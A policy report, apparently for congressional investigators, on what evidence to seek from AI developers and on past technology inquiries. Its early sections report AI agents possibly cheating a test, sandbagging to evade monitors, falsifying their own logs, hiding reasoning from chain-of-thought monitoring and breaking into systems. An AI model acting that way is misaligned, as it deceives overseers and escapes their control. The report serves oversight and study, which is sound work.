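OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra is better aligned, which may well be true. But it also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the flagging system relies partly on that text, some of the drop could be misbehaviour that it no longer catches. A researcher with the raw transcripts could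 judge a sample by the model's actions alone and check whether the improvement held up.

Scores also depend on the software around the model, which gives it tools and instructions, limits its attempts and marks its answers. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on any one try has a 65% chance of passing if the test allows ten independent tries and counts any success. Both figures are correct, so a committee has to ask for the test settings along with the score.

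A test's scoring can also mislead. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found an example in OpenAI's logs of the Hugging Face incident, which they reviewed for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The agents were taking a test that told them to break into software by one specified route, but an estimated 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. As the reviewers understood it, OpenAI's version did not check which route an agent had used, so an agent could have passed by cheating, and the pass rate alone would not have revealed it.

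Congress mostly hears summary figures. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that recent advances in AI were in line with long-term trends. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) cited a forecast that models would reach 87% on a coding benchmark by early 2026. The leading models had scored around 80%, and Anthropic later reported 93% for its Mythos model. Meserole also said Mythos was the first model to complete every task in a widely used cybersecurity benchmark. A perfect score shows that a model has at least the ability the test requires, but not how much more it has.

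A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In the Hugging Face transcripts, agents wrote at length about how the test would score them, and they changed their behaviour to satisfy a check that OpenAI had never set up.

A low score on a test of a dangerous skill is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model that recognizes the test may deliberately underperform. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without the monitors detecting it. This does not show that Astra would do so unprompted, but a committee should ask what else supports a reassuring score, such as a test in which researchers trained the model to do its best.

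A model may also wrongly treat a real situation as a test. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during evaluations, and that Anthropic said it had told the models they were in a simulation. Logs can prove that the break-ins happened, but not whether the models would have done the same if told the systems were real.

### Agent logs and chains of thought

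Activity logs are the best record of what happened in an AI accident. Developers often store them with the agent's chain of thought in one transcript per run. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board. They reconstructed several days of activity by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They also described problems that a committee would face with similar records.

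The biggest difficulty was the length of the transcripts, which often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, a congressional aide reading full time would need more than 30 years to finish them. The reviewers had six days on OpenAI's premises, so they had AI agents do most of the reading, using free computing credits from OpenAI worth about $400,000.

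These AI assistants made mistakes. One initially missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than the reviewers could check closely. They also tended to adopt the perspective of the agent they were examining, and one described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. The reviewers did not notice the assistants lying but were not confident that they would have noticed.

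The records were also incomplete, partly because system resets had wiped stretches of some transcripts. The reviewers estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the log. Every instance the reviewers found was a small and obvious experiment, but they could not rule out subtler ones. If an agent could alter its own log, a committee should ask for any second record that the agent could not alter, such as the logs of the company it attacked.

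Chains of thought may also leave out reasoning that affected what the model did. OpenAI reported that this evidence had become weaker with Astra, describing a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability in the model's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In its safety overview, OpenAI said that Astra could control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to carry out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and most of the worrying results came from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. It still concluded that it needed ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

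The reasoning of later models may be even harder to follow. Astra uses looped transformers, which run calculations through the same layers several times before writing the next piece of text, so more of the work can leave no written trace. The safety experts quoted by Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

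An incriminating chain of thought is therefore much better evidence than an innocent one. If an agent wrote that an action was outside its permitted scope and then took it, the company will struggle to argue that the agent had misread its instructions. If the text contains nothing suspicious, the committee has learned little about why the agent acted, and should give more weight to the commands the agent ran.

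### Training records, weights and the running model

Training records show what a company built and when, including the data it used, the behaviour it rewarded and the number of chips it ran. An engineer can use them to check a company's claim about the size of a training run. For example, 50,000 chips that each average 400 trillion operations a second for 90 days perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in total. If the company's electricity or cloud bills imply a much larger total, the committee has a reason to ask about a second run. The total is a poor measure of a model's ability, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power.

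Training records can also help explain why a model misbehaved. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many followed requests from other agents. The reviewers could not investigate this under the review's agreed scope. With the training records, a committee's experts could confirm what OpenAI had rewarded, though they would probably need further experiments to show that those rewards caused the attack.

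Model weights are the evidence a committee is least likely to be able to use. They are a huge file of numbers, and nobody can reliably determine a model's abilities or intentions by reading them. Someone has to run the model on suitable hardware and test it, ideally with the same tools and instructions the developer used.

Access to the running model is more useful, if it is the right version. Anyone with an account can test a public product, but its filters may block the behaviour a committee wants to study. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI gave the reviewers a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters. It did not let them query the unreleased research model that powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers could not use it either. A committee that expects to run new tests later should ask the company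 to preserve the model as well as its logs.

### Executives, engineers and former staff

Executives are the right witnesses to explain why a company released a model or delayed a warning. They can also say which risks they accepted, which can matter more than whether they understood the technical details. A committee will usually learn more about how a test worked from the engineer who ran it.

Companies sometimes offer a senior official instead. The Levin Center advises investigators to reply that Congress can speak with any employee and is not bound by the company's policy. The Hugging Face review shows why investigators need to speak with engineers. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to understand how the company had assembled the data. The reviewers had mistaken a recurring label in the logs for a project stage, and learned only on their third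 visit that it was an agent's name. A committee aide could easily misread the label in the same way and publish the error.

Former staff can speak without risking their jobs, and they may know about warnings that never reached the board. But their knowledge stops on the day they left, and some have a grievance or still own shares. They may be most useful for telling a committee what to ask for. In the Watergate inquiry, the White House adviser John Dean suggested that President Nixon might have a taping system, and another official, Alexander Butterfield, confirmed it when investigators asked. A former engineer could name a logging system that the company had not mentioned.

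### Existing records and new experiments

A subpoena for documents covers more than the files on a company's own servers. The House Oversight Committee's *Responding to Committee Document Requests* (2016) asks for everything in the recipient's "possession, custody, or control", including documents it has a legal right to obtain or has placed with a third party. For an AI developer, this could include logs held by a cloud provider or a report that an outside tester owes it. Instructions from the House Oversight Committee Democrats (2018) also tell recipients to hand over records they find after the deadline and to certify in writing that they searched diligently. If a company says it cannot find a record, the Levin Center suggests asking who ran the search and whether the company will swear to the result.

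It is much less clear that a subpoena can make a company create a record or run a test. The contempt statute punishes a witness who fails to appear, answer questions or produce papers. It does not mention refusing to run a test, and no leading case appears to extend it that far. It is safer to assume that a committee can compel existing records and testimony about what witnesses already know, but must get anything new by agreement or through legislation.

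Some requests fall between the two. OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and the company said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. It did retrieve exact times for 20 actions, which the reviewers used to check their method of estimating the rest. A committee could probably demand those 20 times, since they already existed in OpenAI's systems. The estimates were new analysis, and a company could reasonably say that a subpoena did not require it to produce them.

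The same difficulty can arise with a simple count. In August 2026, House Democrats asked OpenAI how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had taken unauthorised action outside its boundaries. If nobody at OpenAI had kept a tally, there would be no document to produce. With subpoena power, a committee could demand the logs and count the incidents itself, or question an engineer under oath about the incidents she remembered. It could also offer to accept a written answer in place of some documents. *Protecting Sensitive Data During Congressional Inquiries* (Atkinson, Das and Favre, 2026) recommends that companies propose this trade, because it can spare them a large document production.

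Questions about capability depend most on new tests. A committee may want to know whether a model could disrupt a power grid, but if the developer never tested that, its files will not contain the answer. METR says a full investigation of an AI incident should ask whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances and whether the planned fixes would work. Answering these questions requires running the model again under changed conditions. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

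A developer that avoids a test has no bad result to hand over, which gives it a reason not to test. Legislation could remove that incentive. WPXI reported that proposals before Congress in December 2026 included continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reports. If a law required a test, the results would exist and a committee could subpoena them.

Without such a law, a committee can still negotiate. A developer might let outside experts run agreed tests on its premises in exchange for a narrower document request. The committee would want to choose the tests itself and have the company keep the full results, including any failed runs.

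### Who should see the evidence

Developers have good reasons to restrict some of this material. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without monitoring and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer could not recall the copy. A detailed log of a cyberattack may reveal unrepaired security flaws or information about the victims. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of a developer's model, a technique called distillation. Meserole warned Congress that this passes on a model's abilities without its safeguards. Raw chains of thought would be especially useful for distillation.

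Developers may also share less information voluntarily. Meserole asked for clearer rules on when the government might publish sensitive information volunteered by companies. Giving information to an agency does not keep it from Congress. Covington (2022) describes a confidentiality rule for companies' submissions to a regulator that expressly exempts disclosure to congressional committees. In *Exxon v. Federal Trade Commission* (1978), the D.C. Circuit refused to stop the agency from giving Exxon's trade secrets to Congress, trusting committees to use their powers responsibly.

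A company must place much the same trust in a committee when it deals with one directly. In the Levin Center's suggested answer to a trade secrets objection, the committee promises to let the company argue against publication but keeps the decision for itself. PLI Chronicle (2023) noted that a committee faces no restrictions on how it uses a recording of testimony, and predicted that clips taken out of context would soon appear at hearings and on social media.

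The first argument for wider disclosure is that developers control the evidence. Wijk and colleagues could publish only what OpenAI allowed, apart from a high-level account of their scope and terms. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages from chains of thought, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 for commercial reasons, so they paraphrased others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers had affected their judgement calls in drafting. OpenAI was unusually open for the industry, but readers still have to take much of the account on trust. House Democrats complained in their August letters that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had released the relevant logs.

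Secrecy also makes it harder to correct a committee's mistakes. If only the chair's staff can see the transcripts, nobody else can tell whether the published excerpts are representative. The 2018 House instructions help a little by requiring one set of documents for the majority and another for the minority. Independent researchers would be more likely to spot a technical error, but they may never see either set.

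Closed sessions and reading rooms are the usual compromise. A reading room lets named people inspect documents without keeping copies, which lawyers call in-camera review. The FBI has made hundreds of pages available to Congress this way, according to a Justice Department document. Companies can also ask for a nondisclosure agreement, though Atkinson and colleagues warn that confidentiality remains at risk even with one.

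Investigators can read board papers in a reading room, but to search millions of pages of agent logs they would also need computers and an AI model there. Using the developer's own model would repeat the conflict in the Hugging Face review, and using a rival's could expose trade secrets to a competitor. A committee could instead run an openly available model on machines it controls, though the analysis might be weaker.

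The committee's case for seeing a record and the developer's case for withholding it both depend on the type of record. A committee rarely needs a copy of the weights, since it will learn more from supervised tests at much lower risk. Attack details can stay secret until the flaws are fixed. Developers have a weaker case for withholding test settings, failed evaluations or the reasons for a release, because these usually reveal little that would help an attacker. Chains of thought are the hardest to settle, since they can be both important evidence and valuable to a competitor.

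One compromise is to publish a redacted sample. When a request is too large, the Levin Center recommends a sample chosen by date or person. For agent logs, the committee should draw the sample at random so that the company cannot pick the mildest examples. If none of 100 randomly chosen transcripts contained a particular kind of misconduct, the committee could be about 95% confident that it occurred in fewer than 3% of all the transcripts. In a set of 1,300, more than 30 agents could still have engaged in it, so investigators would also need to search the full set for rare and serious cases.

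## How committees have investigated technology companies

Congress has repeatedly investigated large technology companies since 2017, over foreign propaganda, market power, children's safety and the export of AI chips. Few of these companies fought the inquiries as Backpage did. Most provided some information, and the inquiries differed mainly in what the companies provided.

| Inquiry | What triggered it | Main evidence, and how Congress got it | What it established | What changed |
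|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Intelligence, Russian use of social media, 2017–19 | Intelligence agencies' findings on the 2016 election | Posts and account data, supplied voluntarily | What Russian accounts posted, and whom they targeted | Platforms disclosed more about political advertisements |
| House Judiciary, online markets, 2019–20 | Years of complaints about four companies | About 1.3 million documents, requested by letter; 240 interviews | What executives wrote about rivals and acquisitions | Two modest antitrust laws; the major bills failed |
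| Senate Commerce subcommittee, Facebook, 2021 | Press reports based on leaked documents | A former employee's copies of internal research | What Facebook's researchers had told colleagues | Facebook paused a planned product for children |
| Senate Judiciary, child safety, January 2024 | Growing reports of child abuse online | Testimony from five chief executives, three under subpoena | Little that was new, apart from some staffing figures | A related bill passed the Senate but not the House |
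| House committees and Senate Banking, Nvidia, late 2026 | A press report about a customer's executive | Testimony from the chief executive and the general counsel | That the chief executive believes smugglers took Nvidia chips to China | New compliance posts at Nvidia; bills still pending in early December |

### Platform data and outside researchers

US intelligence agencies reported in January 2017 that Russia had tried to influence the previous year's presidential election, and the Senate Intelligence Committee opened an inquiry that month. Part of the inquiry dealt with the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans on social media. Facebook, Twitter and Google voluntarily, but under public pressure, gave the committee data on accounts they had traced to the agency. After Twitter first briefed committee staff in September 2017, the committee's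 senior Democrat, Mark Warner, told reporters that the presentation was inadequate.

The committee gave the data to two groups of outside researchers, one led by the cybersecurity firm New Knowledge and the other by Oxford University and Graphika, a network analysis company. New Knowledge's report, *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency* (2018), lists 10.4 million tweets, 116,000 Instagram posts, 61,500 Facebook posts and 1,100 YouTube videos.

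The analysis corrected some early impressions and produced findings that an executive could not have supplied from memory. Press coverage had focused on the agency's advertisements, which cost about $100,000. In its report, *Russia's Use of Social Media* (2019), the committee counted nearly 3,400 of them and judged them minor compared with the unpaid posts. New Knowledge found 187 million engagements, such as likes and comments, on Instagram and 77 million on Facebook. The committee also found that the agency had targeted Black Americans more than any other group, and that its activity rose after election day, by 59% on Facebook and 238% on Instagram.

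The companies still controlled what the researchers saw. They had decided which accounts to attribute to the agency, so any account they missed was absent from the data. New Knowledge wrote that none of the three appeared to have handed over a complete set. The Oxford group complained that Google had supplied some information as images and PDFs, which were hard to analyse by computer.

The Senate inquiry provided strong evidence of what the agency did, but its data could not show whether the posts changed anyone's vote. Eady and colleagues (2023), writing in *Nature Communications*, later matched survey answers to the Russian tweets that respondents could have seen. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and they found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

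Relying on outside experts also brought a risk. Days after the two reports appeared, the *New York Times* reported that New Knowledge's chief executive had taken part in a project that imitated Russian tactics in Alabama's 2017 Senate election. He described it as a small experiment. The article gave no reason to doubt the counts, but a committee would want to know about such work before handing over the data.

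Facebook opened a public archive of political advertisements in 2018. Congress never passed the Honest Ads Act, a 2017 bill that would have required such disclosure, but the defence act for fiscal year 2020 authorised the intelligence agencies to support a centre for analysing social media data.

### Internal emails and a million documents

In June 2019 the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee began examining whether Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google had too much power over online markets. That September, Democratic and Republican leaders jointly wrote to the four companies asking for internal records, including executives' emails about particular acquisitions.

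The majority staff's final report, *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020), records that the subcommittee collected 1,287,997 documents and communications, held seven hearings, took testimony from 38 witnesses and interviewed more than 240 people, including competitors and former employees. The document total is less impressive because Google supplied 1,135,398 of them, or 88%. Apple supplied 2,246.

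The best-known evidence was a short exchange from 2012 about Facebook's possible purchase of Instagram. Facebook's finance chief asked Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, whether the aim was to neutralise a potential competitor, to hire talented people or to combine the products. Zuckerberg answered that it was a mixture of the first and the third. Less than an hour later, he wrote that he had not meant that Facebook would buy companies to stop them competing with it. A committee is unlikely to find better evidence of what an executive was thinking, but the defence could still cite the second message.

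The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, sued Facebook in December 2020 over Instagram and another acquisition, and lost at trial in November 2025. The judge ruled that the commission had not proved that the company, by then called Meta, currently held a monopoly. Emails from 2012 were not enough to prove this because it depended on how people used TikTok and YouTube years later.

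In the same inquiry, an Amazon lawyer told the subcommittee under oath in July 2019 that the company did not use individual sellers' data to compete with them. The following April the *Wall Street Journal* reported that employees had done so. The committee threatened Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, with a subpoena, and he agreed to testify. In July 2020 he said that Amazon had a policy against the practice but that he could not guarantee nobody had broken it. In March 2022 members of both parties asked the Justice Department to investigate Amazon for possible obstruction of Congress. No charges are publicly known.

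The staff report concluded that all four companies had monopoly power in some part of their business and recommended breaking some of them up. No Republican on the subcommittee endorsed it. Ken Buck of Colorado published his own report, which accepted much of the evidence but rejected the most drastic remedies. The full committee approved six bills in June 2021. Two became law in December 2022, one on merger filing fees and one on where states can bring antitrust cases. The bills that would have restricted how the largest platforms do business never got a floor vote.

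### A whistleblower's copies and a televised hearing

In August 2021, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked Facebook for its internal research on children's mental health, and the company's reply did not include it. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had left in May, had already copied tens of thousands of pages. She gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories in September, and her lawyers supplied redacted versions to Congress. She testified before a Senate Commerce subcommittee on 5 October.

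According to the most quoted slide, Facebook's Instagram app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. In the underlying survey, that figure was 32% and covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Facebook noted this in an annotated copy it published, adding that on most other problems, more girls said the app helped than said it hurt. Both the slide's headline and the qualification came from inside the company, which is a good reason for a committee to ask for the survey as well as the slide.

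Haugen's documents proved that Facebook's staff had studied the harm and reported it to colleagues, but not that Instagram had caused it, because the evidence was the girls' own descriptions of their feelings. The leak had some effect. Facebook paused work on a version of Instagram for children two weeks after the first article appeared, and more than 40 state attorneys general sued Meta in October 2023.

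A leak gives a committee documents that the company's lawyers haven't screened, but a committee can't count on getting one. A leak is also limited to what the whistleblower could access and thought important. Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, had worked on election and misinformation problems, not on teenagers' mental health, so she could explain how the company made decisions better than she could defend its research on teenagers.

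In January 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned five chief executives about the sexual exploitation of children online. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Shou Chew of TikTok agreed to attend. The committee subpoenaed the other three, Linda Yaccarino of X, Evan Spiegel of Snap and Jason Citron of Discord. According to the committee, X and Discord refused to accept the subpoenas on their executives' behalf, so it enlisted the US Marshals Service to help deliver them.

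The hearing ran for about four hours. Zuckerberg apologised to families in the audience, and Tom Cotton repeatedly asked Chew, who is Singaporean, about ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The executives said that Meta and TikTok each had about 40,000 people working on safety, and that X and Snap each had about 2,300. These figures are hard to compare because the companies differ in size and may count contractors differently. Blumenthal and Blackburn provided more useful evidence by releasing internal Meta emails. In one from 2021, Nick Clegg, a senior executive, asked Zuckerberg for more staff to work on users' wellbeing.

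In July 2024 the Senate voted 91–3 for a package built around the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal and Blackburn had first introduced after Haugen's disclosures. The House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. X had announced a new centre for 100 content moderators just before Yaccarino testified, so the prospect of the hearing may have had more effect than the questioning itself.

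### Nvidia and the diverted chips

US export rules restrict the sale of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China. Diversion evades these rules by sending the chips to China through a buyer in another country. On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, an executive linked to one such buyer, Megaspeed of Singapore, was passing information to Beijing. She was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her and later acknowledged an affair. The newspaper could not establish what she had passed on, and the House chairs' first letter to Nvidia contained no intelligence evidence, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek Nvidia answers on China claims*. China has denied that she was a spy.

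The committees wanted to know whether Megaspeed had diverted chips and what Nvidia knew about it. The Commerce and Justice departments had already given some dates in a joint statement about their investigation, which MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarised. IBTimes UK's *'I Counted Every One of Those Chips'* (2026) gives the dates of Huang's public assurances, which are awkward for him when compared with the departments' dates.

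| Date | Events | Jensen Huang's statements |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation into Megaspeed | |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed | He has seen no evidence of diversion |
| June 2025 | US agents inspect Megaspeed's site; Nvidia puts the company on its "no-sell" list | |
| November 2025 | | Nvidia has "chased down every single concern" |
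| 29 October 2026 | The *New York Times* publishes its report | Nvidia has counted every one of Megaspeed's chips |
| 1 December 2026 | Closed House interview | To the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed diverted no chips |
| 3 December 2026 | Senate hearing | He believes smugglers have taken computers containing Nvidia chips to China |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that Huang could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped selling. He said that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, was responsible for export compliance and checking customers. He remembered discussing Megaspeed with Teter, but not the details.

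The chairs published the transcript on 4 December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". Those totals come from Huang's critics and cover every subject in a very long interview, including his private life. His inability to explain the no-sell decision is more revealing than the totals, because a chief executive might forget a sales figure but would usually know why his company had cut off a large customer.

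Teter gave his own closed interview on 2 December. Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs chair, said Teter had "absolutely" contradicted Huang, but the examples members gave reporters were mostly gaps in Huang's account. Mast said members had asked Teter almost all of the same questions and that Teter knew the answers, according to CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says*. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Teter had disclosed that Alice Huang asked Jensen Huang for a job at Nvidia, which Jensen Huang had not mentioned.

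The clearest conflict was over who ran compliance. Huang had said Teter was "really in charge". Meeks said that Nvidia had no real person in charge, and Engadget's *US lawmakers say NVIDIA lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang's testimony* attributes that statement to Teter. Bloomberg's account, in The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia’s top lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang*, presents the same words as Meeks's own comment. The difference matters because the statement is evidence only if it came from Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. Meeks also said Teter knew of no checks on where Nvidia's H200 chips had gone after the company shipped them to China.

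The two Republican chairs disagreed about Teter's candor. Mast called him "beyond forthright". John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China, said Teter's testimony had many of the same deficiencies as Huang's and that Teter could not give straight answers about export compliance. Moolenaar also told reporters that Megaspeed had been on the no-sell list "for years", though the company had been on it for about 18 months.

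Huang then testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, and he now said publicly that Nvidia's chips had reached China. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said the smuggling happened far down the supply chain, among his "customers' customers' customer".

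Huang also explained Nvidia's decision not to sell to Megaspeed. Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect chips that were still in boxes, and he said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want every box examined, according to the Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026). This account is hard to reconcile with his claim in October that Nvidia had counted every chip. When Elizabeth Warren asked whether the claim was true, he replied that he had "made statements that were truthful".

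Huang's account of when he learned about the ban was vaguer. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that he found out "sometime later", could not recall when, and learned the circumstances only that week. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports that he testified that Teter told him in 2025. Both could be true, but it matters whether he knew by November 2025, when he assured Bloomberg that Nvidia had pursued every concern.

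Huang testified that he had known since 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. He also said Alice Huang had called him for help when Singapore's authorities detained her, and that he believed Teter had then contacted the Commerce Department. Bloomberg's sources said Teter made the call in late summer 2025. So Huang probably had at least two reasons for concern before the November interview, regardless of what he knew about the no-sell list.

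None of this proves that he lied. A person can know about an investigation and think it will find nothing, and Huang said that Nvidia's own inquiries at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. In his prepared text, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators he believed that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to customers that it thought were sending them on to China or would. To disprove this claim, a committee would need to show what people at Nvidia believed when they approved each sale.

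The claim that Megaspeed diverted anything also remains unproven. Bloomberg has reported that restricted Nvidia chips were installed at a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof but was still investigating. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* noted that the joint government statement announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang. Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* reported that in late November the Commerce Department, as a precaution, barred American companies from selling technology to Megaspeed without a licence.

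Prosecutors have also subpoenaed Nvidia, though an unnamed source told NPR that prosecutors do not regard the company as a target (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)). Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not decided whether Alice Huang was a spy. After the hearing, Warren said she believed Jensen Huang had committed a felony by lying to Congress, and that she would talk to her colleagues about a referral to the Justice Department.

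On 30 November, before Huang had given any testimony, Nvidia said it would hire a chief compliance officer and require customers to run software that tracks its chips, WXXI News reported. The company was by then under pressure from the criminal investigation, the press and the coming hearings, so the committees were only partly responsible for these changes.

Nvidia's files could settle more than another day of questioning. They should include the inspection reports from Megaspeed's sites, any note explaining the no-sell decision, and the messages telling people about it. Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, demanded that Nvidia preserve all records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Some evidence may have been lost with the messages Huang deleted.

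### What the productive inquiries shared

The Russia and antitrust inquiries produced the most durable findings, and both relied on material that predated the investigations. A 2012 email or a 2016 post is better evidence than a 2020 recollection because its author was not writing for a committee. Haugen's documents were strong evidence for the same reason. The 2024 hearing had little of this material apart from the Meta emails, and the Nvidia committees had made hardly any public by 4 December.

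Both inquiries also had people who could interpret the evidence. The Intelligence Committee borrowed data analysts, and the antitrust subcommittee had its own specialist lawyers, including Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission. Staff on both inquiries also interviewed people outside the companies, so the antitrust staff could compare Amazon's account of its marketplace with those of merchants who sold there.

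The Russia inquiry ran for 33 months before the committee published its social media volume, and the antitrust inquiry took 16 months. The Nvidia inquiry was one month old when Huang testified, which partly explains its thin record.

Agreement between the parties helped most at the start. In the antitrust inquiry, Republicans signed the first document requests, which made it harder for the companies to dismiss the requests as partisan, but later refused to endorse the conclusions. An inquiry may not need more agreement than that, because anyone can use the documents a committee publishes, including people who dislike its recommendations.

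### Theatre or a usable record

Critics of congressional hearings can point to both poor questioning and poor legislative results. Many senators spend their few minutes trying to get a line on the evening news. Senator John Kennedy asked Huang whether he thought Elvis was still alive. The Business Times' *Jensen Huang begins with ignorance and ends with arrogance* (2026) called one of Katie Britt's questions misinformed and predicted that the hearing would do little to change the minds of Huang's supporters. The main bills from the antitrust inquiry and the 2024 hearing all failed.

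But the Nvidia hearing did add to the record. It produced a clear public admission about Nvidia's chips, two days after a private interview had left reporters with conflicting versions, and an explanation of the no-sell decision that Huang had been unable to give the House. Warren also established that federal investigators had apparently not interviewed Huang or his team about smuggling. The Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers* says Meeks had reported similar testimony from the House interview. That weakens President Trump's claim that there were no national security concerns, because investigators were more likely to miss any concerns if they did not ask Huang or his team about them.

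The order of witnesses helped senators, who questioned Huang the day after Teter had spoken and got him to confirm the job request. The House questioned Huang before Teter, so its members could not test the chief executive's answers against his lawyer's. The House transcript would have helped senators prepare further, but Nvidia's lawyers were entitled to review it first, as The Business Times' *What’s behind the wait for Jensen Huang’s testimony transcript* explained, and it came out a day too late.

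A hearing works best near the end of an inquiry, when members can put a document in front of the witness. A witness who faces only general questions can avoid specifics, but Zuckerberg had to respond to his own emails in 2020. Even "I do not recall" has some value on the record, because the witness cannot later offer a detailed and convenient memory without explaining where it came from. That answer is a poor basis for prosecution, though, since the government would have to prove that the witness did remember.

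Mother Jones' *Congress finally had Jensen Huang in the hot seat* (2026) called the session "must-see television" and urged Congress to do something substantive next. New laws are one test of whether it does, and the past record is discouraging. Regulators, state attorneys general and courts have often acted where Congress did not, though usually with investigations of their own. The Justice Department sued Google two weeks after the House antitrust report, but it had been investigating the company since 2019 and would probably have sued anyway.

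## What Congress has learned from AI developers so far

Since 2023, Congress has directly questioned the companies that train frontier models, mostly through invitations and request letters. Most of the concrete facts it has received had already become public through the companies, their former staff or journalists.

### Testimony and letters before the summer of 2026

Sam Altman first testified on 16 May 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, a claim that senators could have checked against the company's training records. His suggestion that a new agency should license the most capable models was an opinion, and it had changed by May 2025, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

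Altman also told the 2023 hearing that he had no equity in OpenAI. In a late 2024 interview, he said he had held small indirect interests through investment funds. If members of Congress had asked about funds as well as shares, they might have learned this earlier, and it would have been useful background for James Comer's inquiry into Altman's investments three years after the hearing.

On 17 September 2024, the same subcommittee heard from former insiders, including Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former researcher there. Saunders testified that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him and hundreds of other engineers bypass the company's access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Access logs and internal security reviews could have confirmed or refuted this allegation, but the senators had only his testimony.

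In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, sent letters to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asking for their communications with the Biden administration about AI and censorship. His committee subpoenaed Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, but in separate inquiries into how they moderated content.

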